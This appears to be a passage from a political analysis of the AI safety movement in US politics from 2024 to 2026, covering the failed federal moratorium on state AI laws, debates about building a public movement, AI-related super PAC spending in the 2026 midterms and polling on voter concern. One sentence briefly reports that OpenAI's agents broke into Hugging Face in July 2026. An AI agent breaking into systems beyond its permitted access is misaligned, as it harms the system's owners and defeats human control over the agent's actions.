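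In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Theda Skocpol, another political scientist, asked why Congress passed health reform in 2010 but no limit on carbon emissions. Large companies and environmental groups had negotiated the outline of a cap-and-trade system, in which companies would buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit carbon. They expected their deal to win over enough members of Congress to pass it. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up a year later without holding a vote.

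Supporters of health reform had bargained with industry too, but their coalition of unions and community organizations in many states kept up the pressure when the bill was in trouble. Environmental groups relied more on advertising and on polls showing that most people favored action. Conservative activists and media had turned many Republican voters against climate laws, so a Republican senator who made a deal risked losing a primary. Skocpol recommended organizing people outside Washington around a simpler policy that would pay households directly.

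Like the climate negotiators, the AI groups of 2024 had expert proposals, favorable polls and few organized supporters. But the climate bill had other problems. Unemployment was close to 10 percent, senators from coal and oil states in both parties had local jobs to protect, and President Obama put health reform first. Lindsey Graham, the main Republican negotiator in the Senate, withdrew in April 2010.

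Skocpol's comparison is useful because health reform faced the same recession and the same Senate as the climate bill. But health reform was a goal Democrats had shared for decades, and they could finish it under budget rules that require only a simple majority. The Senate had voted in 2009 against using those rules for cap-and-trade. The lack of organized support probably hurt the climate bill, but comparing two bills can't show that more support would have won the missing votes.

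### How the moratorium failed

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's large tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI. Supporters said that companies couldn't cope with 50 different sets of rules, and that the burden would help China. Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state ones. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

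Senate budget rules require the parts of such a bill to concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states wanting certain federal broadband funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

State officials of both parties objected to the moratorium. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against it, about 260 state legislators signed another, and 17 Republican governors wrote their own in June. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted to keep state protections for children. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked the proposal from the populist right. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it.

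Senator Marsha Blackburn was a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for such laws and for children's safety. Other opponents said the exceptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal the next day. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

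The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, and other Republicans would probably have accepted the five-year version if Blackburn had kept supporting it.

The safety groups played a fairly small part in this. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two months later, credits popular opposition channeled by Bannon and Blackburn, and says PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Leicht was arguing against building a movement, so he had a reason to stress opposition that nobody in AI safety had organized. But the events mostly support his account. The attorneys general and governors were defending their own powers, and Blackburn was defending musicians and children. The Center for AI Policy had laid off most of its staff the month before the vote.

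Safety groups may have helped in less visible ways, for example by alerting offices early or connecting opponents who rarely worked together. No published account shows how many votes this changed. Unlike Biden's order, the state laws had strong defenders, but AI safety groups had not created that support.

Those defenders were also less useful against the president than in Congress, because he could act without a vote. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

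### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht took the moratorium's defeat as a reason not to organize public support. In his view, the opposition succeeded because senators believed it was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organizing populist Republicans, the moratorium's supporters could have called the opposition astroturfing, meaning organized or paid support presented as spontaneous. He wrote that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching AI safety groups' funding and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the main funders. Once donors were known to be building a movement, officials could also dismiss people who would have opposed the moratorium anyway.

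Supporters of a movement had told Leicht that a vote counts the same no matter who persuaded the voter. He answered that politicians care about an anti-AI group with 5,000 votes because it may speak for many more people, not because they are trying to win those 5,000. In his view, they are less likely to believe it speaks for others if someone recruited its members for the purpose.

He also doubted that a movement would keep asking for the right things. Arguments about losing control of AI had not attracted a mass following alone, so organizers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, who could then take over the movement. Politicians could also satisfy a general demand for AI regulation with rules that did nothing about catastrophic risks.

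The opposite danger was that the movement would stay committed to outdated demands. Safety experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help, because the technology keeps changing. Leicht cited a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, both of which he considered unworkable by 2025. A small group of experts can drop such a demand in a week, but supporters who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal.

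Leicht argued that both problems are worse because nobody can see the risk of extinction going down. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. An AI safety movement has no such number to show that it should change its demands or that it has won anything. He also compared it with the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, which united very different people behind one large demand but could not transfer their support to other causes. AI safety groups in 2025 mostly asked for measures such as transparency and whistleblower protection, which he thought were too small to inspire anyone.

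Leicht still wanted some public involvement, and he recommended separate organizations for particular groups and issues, such as artists and copyright or workers and automation. His model was Encode, which had combined its youth membership with work on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. He thought opponents would find it harder to blame the whole field if one such group made a mistake.

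One weakness in his argument about astroturfing is that the opposition to the moratorium was highly organized. Bannon has a large audience, attorneys general have staff, and Common Sense Media is a professional advocacy group. Senators accepted their opposition anyway, presumably because they believed these organizers shared their followers' concerns. This suggests that donors should support people who already care about an issue rather than recruit a crowd for a purpose it doesn't share. But Encode, which Leicht recommends, had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so opponents could accuse it of astroturfing too.

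### The turn toward the public

Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the case for a broad movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will eventually pass AI laws, and that the constituencies that get involved will shape them. He doesn't expect the AI safety movement to match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other groups. On this view, Leicht's fear of losing control of the movement matters less, because without allies the laws might not address catastrophic risk at all.

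More groups now try to reach the public. The Future of Life Institute funds videos, and the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program, trains creators for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. One of its fellows, Michaël Trazzi, organized a march past Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March 2026. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Soares spoke at the march, and he and Yudkowsky had met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's office the month before.

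Some of the trouble that Leicht predicted has occurred. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to communicate AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would want to shut the labs down.

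In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that an organized movement gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism led to few attacks on oil executives. That comparison is fair, but it concerns how often violence happens. Leicht worried about how opponents would use any mistake or excess, and they may need only one attack to discredit the movement.

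### Whose concerns the alliance defends

The alliance against the moratorium faced a different choice in 2026. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes it as a trade. Congress would adopt a federal version of the strictest state laws on the most advanced AI, make it easier to enforce, and give more money and authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute. In return, the industry would get preemption, meaning federal law would override many state laws on AI development.

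A group that cared only about catastrophic risk might have accepted this trade or at least considered it. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. He thinks the groups rejected the trade because they expected a better deal later, as AI became a bigger issue, and because they were committed to the allies who had helped them defeat the moratorium. He believes that most of those allies, such as child-safety groups, unions and populists, would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk.

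This is the best evidence that supporters of AI regulation may not defend measures against catastrophe. People who want to protect children or musicians have no particular reason to save a rule on testing AI for biological weapons. They may even help defeat it if the deal containing it weakens their own protections. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and says it was unlikely to pass, so the immediate loss was probably small. He was more concerned that other politicians would see what happened to Trahan and avoid proposing compromises.

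Leicht had feared this drift from a mass movement, but here it occurred in a professional advocacy group. The group needed its allies much as a movement needs its members, and it adjusted its message to suit them.

The alliance has still protected some measures against catastrophe. If the moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the vote, and New York could not have enforced its RAISE Act, which also covers severe risks from advanced AI. Attorneys general and child-safety groups had no special interest in either law, but the alliance protected both because they were state laws. This protection lasts only as long as the main threat to safety rules is a ban on state laws in general. A bill that overrode only the rules on advanced AI and left child-safety laws alone would divide the alliance.

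### Election money

The industry also drew lessons from the fight, and in August 2025 its supporters launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces the model to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked critics. Leading the Future has Democratic and Republican arms, and a nonprofit that can run issue ads without naming its donors.

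On the other side, Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Its co-founder, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, also led Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The totals for both networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026):

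| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected in November 2026 | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Public First spent about 40 times the Center for AI Policy's 2025 budget. The success rates of 59 and 85 percent are weak evidence of either network's influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI.

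The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act in the state legislature. Public First spent $15 million for him, or $19 million according to Leicht, but he lost to Micah Lasher. Leicht considered Lasher the likely winner from the start, so the spending against Bores may not have caused his loss. Still, the race showed that safety advocates could outspend the industry almost two to one and lose with their best-known candidate.

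Leading the Future's victory also hurt its own side. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he wouldn't give again. Leicht thought the victory had hurt the safety side too. He reported that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI, because any race that attracted AI money turned into a fight about AI.

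Both networks mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported by HR NEWS, they had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their money therefore can't explain much of the 3 November results. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a clear Democratic victory in which several winners had campaigned against data centers and technology billionaires. Republicans were also defending an unpopular president, so AI was at most one of several causes.

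Voters elected to Congress Scott Wiener, who wrote the AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a broad AI law in Colorado. Public First had helped both. The group did less well with Republicans. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several it supported lost. One exception was Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

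The industry's campaign spending didn't always work. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning Republican candidate for governor of Florida, who later supported state AI rules. In South Carolina, Senator Darline Graham lost a strongly Republican state despite more than $4 million from the network. But the industry still has the easier task in Congress, because a new law needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

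The safety side now has a well-funded group that can reward and punish politicians, which it lacked in 2024. But much of the group's money comes from one AI company, Anthropic. Leicht expects employees of AI companies to give much more as those companies sell shares to the public, and wants that money spread over many organizations with different views. In Patashnik's terms, Anthropic and its staff are a constituency with a large investment in the rules. If Anthropic's interests change, AI safety could lose its biggest political donor. A party of voters or a union would usually change position more slowly.

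### How much voters care

The polls of autumn 2026 give very different impressions of AI's salience, mainly because their questions differ. In September 2026, 1 percent of Americans named the advancement of computers and technology in response to Gallup's open-ended *Most Important Problem* question, the same share as in April 2024. Gallup may count someone who worries about AI taking jobs under unemployment, which also stood at 1 percent.

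As in 2023, the figure is much higher when a pollster names the issue. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. It ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84 percent but almost level with abortion and gun policy. Regulating AI had also ranked 11th, out of 15 priorities, in Morning Consult's 2023 survey. The surveys used different lists and questions, so the matching ranks don't prove that nothing changed, but they suggest that AI has not become one of the issues that usually decide elections.

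The highest figures come from questions that ask only about AI. A Quinnipiac University poll, reported in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), found that nearly three quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails. These voters could still choose a candidate because of prices, and congressional staffers expected them to. In an April survey in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent of senior congressional staffers put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living.

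The staffers may have underestimated data centers. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. The NBC exit poll doesn't show how AI compared with other issues. It asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from six options that did not include AI, according to *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a report on the poll by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

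### Campaigns or events

Worry about AI was already growing before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for AI models, in July 2026. *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a Fox News survey from December 2025, found that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up from 20 percent a year before, an increase that the break-in doesn't easily explain.

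The incidents may have added to the worry, but they had little visible effect on answers to the open question about the country's main problem. In Gallup's topline results, less than half a percent of Americans named technology in the first weeks of July, and 1 percent did in August and September. In a sample of about 1,200, a few people could account for that difference. The figure had also reached 1 percent in April, before the incidents.

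By October, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports these results from a survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. They show that the central concern of AI safety now has very wide support, but the survey has no earlier figures for the same questions, so nobody can tell how much of it the incidents produced.

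Data centers probably did more than either the incidents or the safety groups to turn worry into votes. A proposed building gives people a date, a place and an official to blame. In 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict such projects. In Pew Research Center's October survey, 61 percent of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centers nearby. WSHU reports that people worried mostly about noise, energy use and the environment. AI safety groups did little to start these disputes, and a company could end many of them by building somewhere else, without making its AI any safer.

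Campaigns may still have affected how people understood events. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology executives were warning that AI could cause human extinction while building bunkers. A politician could hardly have used that line if scientists and company heads had kept their fears private. But no poll separates the effect of the warnings, books and videos from the effect of news coverage, and the campaigns were still small when worry began to rise.

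The issue has also become somewhat more partisan, at least in how much people care about it. In Pew's October survey, 54 percent of voters who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 percent of those who supported Republicans. That 20-point gap is much smaller than the 51-point gap on climate, and large majorities of both parties want AI under human control. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Democratic politicians have more reason than Republicans to try to win over those voters after winning elections with attacks on technology companies. But any AI law they write in the new Congress will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
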